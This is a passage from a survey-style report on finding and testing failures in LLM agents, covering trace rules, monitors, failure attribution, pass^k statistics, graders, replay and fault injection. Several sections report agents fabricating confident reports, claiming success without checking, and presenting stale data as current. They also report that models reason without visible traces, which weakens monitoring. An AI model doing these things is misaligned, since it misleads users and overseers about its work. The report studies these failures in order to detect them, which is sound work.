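In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text caused a model service to reject a request. A bug in the logging code then put the error message where the next job expected notes on recent news. The model running that job wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send log messages to a separate channel.

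Wu counts four incidents as fabrications of this kind, although ordinary code, not a model, produced the false report in one of them. Such fabrications are especially hard to catch because the user receives a fluent message on schedule, which looks like evidence that the system works.

Other incidents had less to do with what a model wrote:

- The agent saved some notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, without any sign that the surrounding software reserved that name. The file switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short code, which the software then removed. The user got no replies for 13 hours.
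- A digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The real cause, a used-up quota, was in the original response, but three layers of software had each dropped part of it.
- A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system denied it access to a disk. The system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the software recorded this as normal.

Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the assistant's audit, a daily run of its configuration and behavior checks, could have prevented them. It would have fully prevented none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the failure involved something no check had ever covered. The checks Wu added afterwards were much better at stopping repeats, earning at least half marks in 13 of the 15 cases. Sixty-seven checks had never worked, and for months they had been running empty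 code and reporting success.

These figures describe one system with one unusually attentive operator. Wu selected incidents that automated checks had missed, which partly explains the low success of the unit tests. The sample excludes failures that were still hidden in June, and the 70 percent is a rough estimate. Wu and Claude, which had helped build the assistant, classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also drafted the paper. Many of the faults were in scheduled jobs and ordinary scripts, so the count doesn't measure how often letting a model choose its own steps causes problems.

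Hidden failures also occur in systems other than Wu's assistant. In 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures, including work that passed its unit tests but left out a security requirement.

### Rules and checks on the trace

The simplest detectors are rules that code applies to the trace, such as the no-progress detector described earlier. For the gift-card refund, a rule could flag any run in which the harness shortened a list of charges before the model requested a refund. This rule would take a few lines of code and catch every case of this kind, but somebody has to think of it first, and Wu's audit suggests that people often fail to do so.

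A language model can draft some of the rules from the agent's own instructions. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built a tool called AgentPex that works in three steps:

1. It converts a trace into a standard form with the instructions, the tool schemas and all the messages.
2. A model extracts explicit rules, such as which tool must come before which, and predicts the sequence of calls that the request needs.
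3. Other model calls compare the trace with each group of rules and give scores out of 100.

AgentPex evaluated 424 simulated customer-service runs. In one, an airline customer with seven reservations asked the agent to cancel the ones she had made by mistake. The agent canceled the right two, so the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85, partly because the agent never looked at the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. If a cancellation had failed without an error, the agent would still have reported success.

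AgentPex also marked the agent down for saying that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. If every broken rule raised an alarm, minor violations like this one would make the skipped confirmation hard to notice, so somebody has to decide which rules matter enough to raise one.

Checks that compare the answer with the tool results, like the monitor Kaynar and colleagues built, catch many fabrications but would pass the gift-card refund, because the email and the payment system both show that the customer received $29. A completion check based only on receipts for the refund and the email would pass it too.

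### Statistical signals and a second model

Another approach is to look for runs that differ from successful ones, without specifying what a mistake looks like. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared several such signals on 660 simulated airline and retail runs. In most of the failed runs, the agent ended by giving up politely. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

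| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Difference in the model's internal state | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Another model's judgment | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Run length is a good signal of failure in the airline tasks, where failing agents kept trying for longer before they gave up. In the retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so an alarm for long runs would have tended to flag the successful ones. An operator would have to learn what length is normal for each kind of task.

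The best signal comes from the internal values that the model computes for each token. Naagarajan and Streif recorded them just before each reply and measured how far they were from the average over successful runs:

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h_t is the list of d numbers at step t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number over successful runs. The score for a run is its largest z_t. This method needs no examples of failure, but it needs access to the model's internals. It was also much weaker on the hardest cases, runs without a single tool error, where its AUROC was 0.624.

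Comparing the wording of runs was a fragile signal. It scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547 when an open model did, on the same task.

The judge in this test, Mistral-24B, labeled 99 percent of the runs failures. About 90 percent had failed, so it was usually right, but its verdicts couldn't separate good runs from bad ones. The table uses the probability it gave for each verdict, which was also no better than guessing. Advani's five judges did little better on false claims of success. In Wu's assistant, a model that reviewed the previous day's output found a real fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it also reported a truncation that hadn't happened. In the gift-card run, no judge could tell from the messages alone that two charges were missing.

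Some judges also read the reasoning that the agent's model writes before each call, but models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also covers the institute's finding and reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with problems that would take the student at most 6 minutes for earlier models.

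### When failures are rare

In a working product most runs succeed, which makes every detector look worse. Let π be the share of runs that fail, R the share of failures the detector catches and F the share of good runs it flags by mistake. The share of its alarms that are real is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 2 percent of refund runs fail, and a detector catches half of them but also flags 10 percent of good runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 10 of the 20 failures and 98 good runs, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag at most about 1 percent of good runs.

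A detector like this can still save work. The 108 flagged runs contain ten failures, while 108 runs chosen at random would contain about two. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to decide which runs people should read first. It would be a poor basis for canceling refunds automatically. It also scores the whole run, so it can raise an alarm only after the refund has been issued.

That is still much sooner than in Wu's incidents, where finding a hidden failure typically took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. Wu suggests that teams record how long each failure stayed hidden and who noticed it. Wu also now spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, and has continued to find more problems this way than with the automated checks.

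### Finding the step that caused the failure

Failure attribution starts with a run known to have failed and tries to identify the step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately made the run fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies exactly that step.

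The standard test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the first methods, which asked a model to find this step by reading the whole run at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowing the search to one half. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the accuracy reported with the dataset was 25.5 percent on one part and 8.8 percent on the other.

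*Diagnosing with Insights* improves on this with a tool called AgentScope, which breaks the problem into smaller questions:

1. It turns the trace into a graph. Each step gets a summary of its purpose, action and result, and arrows connect it to the steps that depend on it.
2. It runs a separate check for each type of failure. One asks a model whether a tool call matches the purpose of the step before it. Others look for loops, early stops or missing information. Every possible failure stays on a list with its evidence.
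3. A model picks the failure on the list that best explains the bad outcome, which may not be the first one.

In tests with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentScope's accuracy ranged from 25 to 78 percent on the 126 runs from automatically generated agent systems, and from 22 to 34 percent on the 58 runs from hand-designed systems. It ranged from 28 to 54 percent on a new set of runs, made by inserting errors into successful ones. The inserted errors followed the same list of failure types that AgentScope checks for, which may have raised its accuracy. Even so, someone who relied on it would often start at the wrong step.

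Another method, *DeFA* (2026), asks a model whether correcting a step would have saved the run. In one example, one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave a wrong count. DeFA chose step 16, which matched the human label. However, the model only estimates what would have happened, without rerunning the task with the correction.

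The labels are also uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that choosing the decisive step can take expert knowledge and that the answer is often ambiguous. Naagarajan and Streif tried to identify the step by replay, looking for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 percent, had such a step. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible.

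When an agent gave up, the researchers followed the convention of marking the step where it did so, which is usually the last. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right in 67 to 96 percent of these cases. On failures the researchers could confirm by replay, the same rule did little better than chance. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule of this kind from a method's score. For example, a method with 80 percent accuracy adds only 5 points if naming the last step already gets 75 percent. By this measure, the methods they tested added nothing on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

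Replay would work on the gift-card run, since no later action in the shop's normal process reverses a refund. It would identify the second step, where the model called `refund_charge`. But the mistake that needs fixing came just before, when the harness dropped two charges from the list. Methods limited to the agents' outputs can't trace the mistake to the harness, so an engineer who trusted them might rewrite the model's instructions and leave the harness unchanged.

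## Testing software that behaves differently on each run

Suppose the engineer repairs the harness so that it sends all four charges to the model, and wants to confirm that the agent no longer refunds a gift card. In a fixed pipeline, one passing test on those four charges would be enough until somebody changed the code, but with the agent it shows only that the model picked the right charge on that run.

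### What ordinary tests assume

An ordinary test compares a program's output with a stored answer. This works only if the same input always gives the same output and the tester can foresee which paths are worth checking. Neither condition holds for an agent, because the model's replies vary and even the refund agent has tens of thousands of possible sequences of calls.

There may not be a single right output either, since many emails would confirm the refund equally well. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* adds that there is no accepted measure of how much testing an agent needs. Programmers often measure the share of code that their tests execute, but a single refund run executes nearly all of the ten-line loop.

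Tests of ordinary software can also pass and fail on the same code. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that attributes 2 to 16 percent of test failures in large projects to these "flaky" tests. Programmers can usually remove the cause, such as a dependence on the clock or on files left by another test. An agent's behavior still varies after they have removed all such causes, and customers experience that variation too.

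Rerunning flaky tests until they pass, the usual workaround, is especially misleading for agents. An agent that fails half the time would pass 87.5 percent of the time if the test allowed three attempts.

Much of an agent can still have ordinary unit tests. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends them for tools, memory and knowledge bases, which behave the same way each time. A tester can also check most of the harness by replacing the model with a script that returns fixed replies:

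| Scripted reply | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Another tool call, every time | Stop at the step limit |
| An empty reply | Report an error, not a completed task |
| A refund with the amount "$49.00" | Reject the call |
| A $240 refund without approval | Block it and ask the user |

These tests are fast, cheap and repeatable. Searching the code for unbounded loops doesn't require running the agent either. But only runs with the real model can show how often it picks the right charge.

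### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on one run. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs, called pass@k, and the chance of success in all k, called pass^k, are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of runs, at least one of eight runs is almost certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, when one good result is enough, as when a programmer can pick the best of several solutions. It recommends pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, when users need consistent results, as when a shop handles refund requests.

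Two agents with the same average can differ in pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80 percent of the time on the rest. Both average 90 percent. For the second agent, the chance of eight successes on a randomly chosen task is

(1 + 0.8^8) / 2 = (1 + 0.168) / 2 = 0.58

or 58 percent, compared with 43 percent for the first agent. The second agent's failures all fall on half of the tasks, so the other half keep a perfect record however often it repeats them. At 50 runs per task, its pass^k would still be 50 percent, while the first agent's would be about 0.5 percent. In general, pass^k for a set of tasks is the average of each task's p^k, which is at least as large as the average p raised to the power k.

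Real agents show the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, the 2024 customer-service test that introduced pass^k. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of individual runs but completed 25 percent of the tasks in all eight runs. If every task had had the same 61 percent success rate, only 2 percent would have been completed in all eight.

An average score can hide tasks that an agent passes on some runs and fails on others, so it helps to keep the results for each task as well. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent run five times on 32 scenarios passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

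Estimating pass^k takes some care. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. With nine successes in ten runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 20 percent. Calculating 0.9^8 instead would give 43 percent, and this shortcut overstates reliability when averaged over many tasks.

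### How many runs a test needs

An agent that fails 10 percent of the time still has about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 runs in a row without a failure. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 30 successful runs therefore only rule out failure rates above about 10 percent. When no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

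Comparing two versions of an agent takes more. Suppose the old version succeeds at a rate p₁ and the new one at p₂. The number of runs needed for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, meaning the test reports a difference in 5 percent of comparisons where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning the test detects a real difference of this size 80 percent of the time.

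| Fall in the success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| From 90 to 60 percent | about 30 |
| From 90 to 80 percent | about 200 |
| From 90 to 85 percent | about 680 |
| From 90 to 88 percent | about 3,800 |

Comparing 100 runs of each version would catch a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 80 percent only about half the time. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which can be enough early in development because changes then tend to have large effects. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against blocking a code change because of one evaluation run, and recommends tracking pass rates over batches of runs.

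At 2 cents a step, 400 four-step refund runs would cost $32. Long runs on expensive models cost much more. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run costs $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Stopping a test early

Bhardwaj designed AgentAssay to reduce this cost. Its verdict on an agent can be pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose the shop requires a success rate of at least 85 percent. If 45 of 50 runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 79 to 96 percent, so the verdict is inconclusive. If 180 of 200 runs succeed, the lower limit rises just above 85 percent and the agent passes.

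AgentAssay can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, using a method called the sequential probability ratio test. To decide whether the success rate is 90 percent or only 80 percent, it works like this:

1. The score starts at 0.
2. Each success lowers the score by ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118. Each failure raises it by ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693.
3. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. These limits keep the chance of failing a good agent to about 5 percent and of passing a bad one to about 10 percent.

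An agent passes the test after 20 successes in a row and fails it after five failures in a row. If the agent's true success rate is 90 percent, the test takes a little over 50 runs on average. It needs fewer runs than comparing two versions, partly because it treats the required rate as known.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping early cut the number of runs from 100 to 22. But every run succeeded, and a test passes in the fewest runs when none of them fail, so stopping early would save fewer runs with agents that sometimes fail. The average run also used only 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, far fewer than most agents use.

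AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints", which summarize features of each run such as its length and steps. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86 percent power to detect changes in behavior, compared with zero for pass rates. The pass rate stayed at 100 percent throughout, so neither method had a fall in success to detect. The experiment shows that fingerprints respond to changes in how an agent works, but not that they detect when it gets worse.

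The complete system's reported saving of 100 percent comes from analyzing old traces instead of making new runs. Those traces can show whether past runs broke a rule, but as Bhardwaj acknowledges, they can't show whether a new version is worse, because that version has no past runs. Reusing the old version's traces still roughly halves the cost of comparing the two versions.

### How much scores vary

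Published benchmark scores often come from one run of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs by testing each of twelve setups ten times on 500 real programming problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a setup, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

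Setting the temperature to 0, so the software always picks the top-scoring token, didn't remove the variation. Rounding and the way a service groups requests can still change the scores slightly. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens before the wording diverged. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

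Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Their harnesses never compacted the context, so the study leaves out any variation that compaction adds.

Newer models also vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench for five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same model failed at least once in its five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, 21 of 43 passes were on such tasks.

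On a benchmark of professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Five runs can also give an unreliable measure of how much results vary. In one set of repeats, 25 percent of Sonnet's tasks moved between pass, partial and fail, but in another set, on 50 of the same tasks, 46 percent did.

An agent may also fail to finish. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that in 42 percent of its combinations of task and setup, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

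Single tool calls are much more repeatable than long runs. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard ten times at temperature 0. Only 0.7 percent of tasks ever changed between correct and incorrect for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.0 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 2.7 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a long run, small differences can build up over many more steps.

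The audit also tested harmless changes to the request, such as adding a label around it. Average accuracy barely changed, but some tasks began to pass and others to fail. The paper reports that rewording had 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning. Those ratios are too high because they compare variation in individual results with variation in the average of 150 tasks, which is naturally smaller. The paper's tables imply that any two wordings gave different results in 0.3 to 4.4 percent of cases. When individual results are compared for both, rewording changed about 20 times as many as rerunning did for the small Llama. The ratio was much lower for the other two models.

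Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. Malformed output caused 30 percent of the small Llama's failures, 7 percent of the larger Llama's and under 1 percent of Gemini's. Constrained decoding might therefore help the small Llama but could do little for Gemini.

### What a test can grade

To count successes, a tester needs a rule for deciding whether a run succeeded, which engineers call a test oracle. For the refund agent, it could examine:

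- **The final state.** The test payment system shows one $49 refund of a duplicate charge, and the customer has one email confirming it.
- **Properties every run must keep.** The agent never refunds more than the charge, and never confirms a refund before the payment system does.
- **The distribution of paths.** Over 200 runs, the agent checks the list of charges again after the refund about as often as it used to.
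- **The exact path.** The agent calls `list_charges`, `refund_charge` and `send_email`, once each and in that order.

Checks on the distribution apply only to batches of runs. The others can give different verdicts on the same run.

| Run | Final state | Properties | Exact path |
|---|---|---|---|
| List charges, refund $49, send email | pass | pass | pass |
| List charges, refund $49, list charges again, send email | pass | pass | fail |
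| List charges, send email, refund $49 | pass | fail | fail |
| List charges, refund 49 cents, send email promising $49 | fail | pass | pass |

The exact-path test rejects the run in the second row because the agent took a sensible extra step and checked the refund. It accepts the 49-cent refund because the tool names are in the right order. Adding the arguments to the test would catch that mistake, but a test that required `ch_102` would reject a refund of `ch_101`, which is just as good. For this reason, Google advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. An exact path makes sense when the order itself is a requirement, such as checking a customer's identity before showing her account.

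Final-state checks accept any route to the right result, so they miss harm along the way. In the third row, the customer would have received a false promise if the refund had then failed. Final-state checks can also miss broken rules, as happened in the benchmarks that did not reveal losses from compaction. Property checks catch such violations, but an agent that does nothing would pass every check for forbidden actions, so a tester needs both kinds.

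A shift in the distribution of paths can reveal a change before the success rate falls, but it doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. The agent may have stopped checking its refunds, which the shop should investigate, or it may have stopped making a useless call, which saves the shop money.

Even a sensible oracle can be wrong. In a test of a flight-booking agent, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, but the grader marked the run as a failure. An airline might well agree with the grader, so the test has to specify whether loopholes are acceptable.

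A grader can also pass runs that failed. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen who studied pinned rules) describes such an error in tests based on τ-bench. To work out the correct final state, the benchmark's scoring function reset the database and carried out the reference solution, but it never restored the database as the agent had left it. Chen's harness scored each run again after the session ended, when the database contained the reference solution. The agents appeared to succeed in 94.3 percent of 4,320 runs. Replaying their actual calls on a clean database lowered the success rate to 65.5 percent and changed which agent ranked first.

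A known bad run can expose this kind of error. Before testing the refund agent, the shop could check that the grader fails a run with no refund and passes a correct one.

### Replaying a recorded run

Replay makes a test more repeatable by returning recorded results instead of calling the real model or tools. Full replay does this for every model and tool call. It reproduces an old run without calling the model, but it tests only the ordinary code that connects the model to the tools.

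Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, also run selected parts live. One of their recorded incidents involves an agent that used an order number as the amount of a refund. To test a new limit on refunds, Chronicle:

1. Returns the model's recorded request, with the wrong amount.
2. Runs the new refund tool on that request, in a test environment.
3. Checks that the tool blocks the refund.

Chawla and Koul tested this method on six incidents, and in each one the old code failed and the repaired code passed. Replaying the tool's recorded result as well would have made both versions fail, because the repaired code would never have run. Chawla and Koul simulated the models and wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would find in practice.

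The gift-card repair changes what the model receives, so the model has to run live. The engineer can replay the four charges, let the repaired harness pass them to the model, and repeat the step 200 times. Every run then starts from the same data as the original mistake.

Replay becomes less reliable once the agent does something new. If the model asks for the charges from a particular week, the record may contain no matching call. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends setting a rule for unmatched calls in advance. For example, the test could mark such a run as inconclusive or send the call to a simulated service.

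A matching call can also return an outdated result. If the agent refunds $49 and checks the list again, a recording made before the refund will show both charges but no refund. The agent might then issue a second refund, an error caused by the test rather than the agent. A simulated payment system that updates its records avoids this problem if the tester resets it before each run. Neither method will detect changes made to the real payment system since the recording.

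### Simulated users

Some tests need a customer who answers questions, and a second model often simulates one. This allows thousands of test conversations, but simulated customers differ from real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 human users with 31 models simulating users on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more favorably. For example, a simulated customer may begin with her order number and both charges, while a real one may write only "you charged me twice". An agent that never asks for missing details could do well with the simulated customer but badly with the real one.

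Simulated users also break their own instructions, for example about when to reveal information. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated users' most common failure barely shows in the agent's score. A team therefore also needs to check the simulated user's messages in some conversations, and to test with real people before relying on the success rate.

### Injecting faults

Most tests cover only the case where every tool works. Fault injection means making a tool fail on purpose, as in the earlier experiments on loud and quiet faults and on fabrication. Few teams seem to do this routinely. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 percent of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those concerned security.

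Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, combine fault injection with replay:

1. The agent completes a task with working tools, and the software records every result.
2. The agent repeats the task. Matching calls return the recorded results, except for one that the software changes, for example into a timeout or an old value.
3. If the agent then makes calls that aren't in the record, they go to the live tools.
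4. The developer adds a possible remedy and repeats the task with the same fault.

The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. An agent could pass a scenario without completing the task if it reported the problem honestly. The best of five agents, running on DeepSeek, passed 105 scenarios, and the weakest, running on Llama, passed 77.

| Type of fault | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
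| Timeouts, errors, denied permissions and changed formats | 92% |
| Old, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data | 48% |
| Malicious instructions and false claims | 92% |

In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents presented it as current, although the result included the year. The other two gave a recent figure of about 1.43 billion.

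Automatic retries raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. No remedy raised its score on old data above about 4 out of 10. The timeout result is partly due to the test's design, because the fault affects only one call and the retry then receives the normal result. In a real outage, the retry might fail too.

AgentCheck never combines faults, so it would miss failures that occur only when two happen at once, such as a refund that times out while the list of charges is out of date. For tools that change something, the test also needs its own record of which changes took effect. Without that record, testers can't tell whether a retry after a timeout issued a missing refund or a duplicate.

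Fault injection, like rules for checking traces, covers only faults that somebody has thought of, but each real incident can add a new one to the tests. After the gift-card refund, the shop could shorten the list of charges in some test runs and count how often the agent requests the rest.

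## How much control to leave to the model

A team whose agent fails its tests too often can move some of the agent's decisions into code. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, recommends starting with the simplest design that works, because agents often cost more and take longer. Agentless, a coding system from the same year, supports that advice. Its code always ran the same stages: find the faulty part of a program, write several repairs, and test them. It still solved more problems on a standard benchmark than the open-source agents of the time.

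Simple loops soon did well too. In late 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 percent of the problems on another version of that benchmark, the best score at the time, using only a command line and a text editor, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026).

### Three positions

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that programmers should write the order of steps in code whenever they know it. Their example is a program that fetches eight web pages, summarizes each and writes a report. If the model controls the loop, it may fetch one page twice, skip another or write the report too soon. A three-line loop in code visits every page once and calls the model only for the summaries. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes, but only code rules them out. Their design is less rigid than the refund pipeline, because the model's answer can select a branch or steer a loop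 whose limits are set in code. They also accept that open-ended research may go better with the model in charge.

Anthropic now recommends letting the model decide what to do within limits set by code. It argues that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve. Developers should therefore continue to remove code that the model no longer needs, but keep the code that controls cost and security. For example, the harness can prompt the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. This is easier with a dedicated tool like `refund_charge` than with a general command line, because the harness receives the charge and the amount as separate arguments.

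O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, asks whether the harness needs a fixed loop. He suggests that a model trained to write its own loop might do better than one using a loop that engineers carefully design. Anthropic sells a milder version of this idea, described in *A harness for every task* (2026), in which Claude writes a script for the task and ordinary software runs it. One script can start hundreds of agents, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. The user can read the script and run it again.

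### Four comparisons on the same tasks

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script that used no language model with an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, at fetching breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website. Both were run on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) had three models translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. They kept the prompts and tools the same and changed only whether code or the model determined the order of steps, when to retry and when to stop.

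The other two studies simulated customer service. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the model the whole procedure in one prompt with having code show it one task at a time and pick the next task from the tool results. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison, except that an extra model call picked each branch.

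| Study and model | Measure | More control in code | More control in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Right decisions about which reports to fetch | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| | Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Lwin and Kumar, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Translations that passed every test | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Balaji and colleagues, GPT-4o | Score for following the procedure, out of 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
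| Dennis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, insurance claims | Conversations that didn't fail | 83% | 95% |
| | Cost per conversation | $0.17 | $0.22 |

With all three models, model control produced more translations that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 points, although Lwin and Kumar conclude that a fixed order is steadier and doesn't reduce quality. The fixed order had slightly higher average accuracy across test cases because its bad runs were a little less bad, but even among the worst runs the difference was at most one point. Costs differed much more. For programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost more than $140 under model control and about $40 with a fixed order.

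The two customer-service studies reached seemingly contradictory results because they tested different things. Balaji and colleagues used code to choose the next task based on a field such as the risk level, while Dennis and colleagues used a model, which sometimes chose badly. One travel agent asked the customer the same question three times. Dennis and colleagues' result is evidence against dividing a procedure among many narrow model calls, but it provides little evidence about letting code choose the order.

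The studies scored conversations differently, too. Balaji and colleagues gave zero to any conversation with a missing, extra or misplaced tool call, which favors a design that enforces the order. They also work for Observe.AI, which runs this design for its clients. Dennis and colleagues had a language model grade the conversations. When a second model regraded them, the single prompt did significantly better on 11 of 15 measures, and the graph did significantly better on none.

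### Testing the case for delegation

The case for delegation starts from the premise that some tasks can't be planned in advance. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared a prompt-based workflow with two coding agents running the same model, Qwen3-Coder. On the simplest errors, the workflow succeeded 52.9 percent of the time, while OpenCode did better by 28.6 percentage points and Claude Code by 43.4. Since the two agents used the same model, the gap between them must come from their harnesses, so the freedom to choose steps may not explain all of the agents' gain over the workflow.

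Many jobs given to agents can be planned, though. Even the insurance procedure, with 55 stages, fits in a prompt. A plan can also help when the model still chooses its own steps. On 12 financial office tasks, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that an agent passed more checkpoints with detailed instructions than with brief ones, at about the same cost.

The evidence is mixed on another premise, that models recover from surprises. Strong recent models often handle an explicit error well, but faults that produce no error message still mislead them. Balaji and colleagues tested GPT-4o in two designs, one with a single prompt and one in which code chose the next task. It scored 0.87 in both when everything worked. When a tool failed, its score fell to 0.51 with the single prompt but stayed at 0.86 when code chose the next task. Schulz and colleagues couldn't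 test whether their agent would adapt to a redesigned website, because the site didn't change during the study.

The last premise is that hand-written flows become outdated as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as its context filled up, so Anthropic added code that reset the context. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight". Models have also become better at choosing what to keep in context. Anthropic reports that, with the same compaction setup, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent on a web-search test, Opus 4.5 scored 68 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 84 percent.

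These are a company's results for its own models, but they make the premise convincing for code that compensates for a model's weakness. The premise doesn't apply to code that enforces the shop's own policy, such as a $100 limit on refunds without approval, which is just as useful with a better model.

### Testing the case for a fixed order

Code can guarantee the order of steps, but not that each step is done correctly. Schulz and colleagues' script collected five documents it should have skipped, because it sometimes read the wrong part of the page or a part that was still loading. The cause was visible in the logs, and the errors stopped after the script was repaired. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and the researchers don't know why. Mistakes in code are often easier to trace and fix than an agent's.

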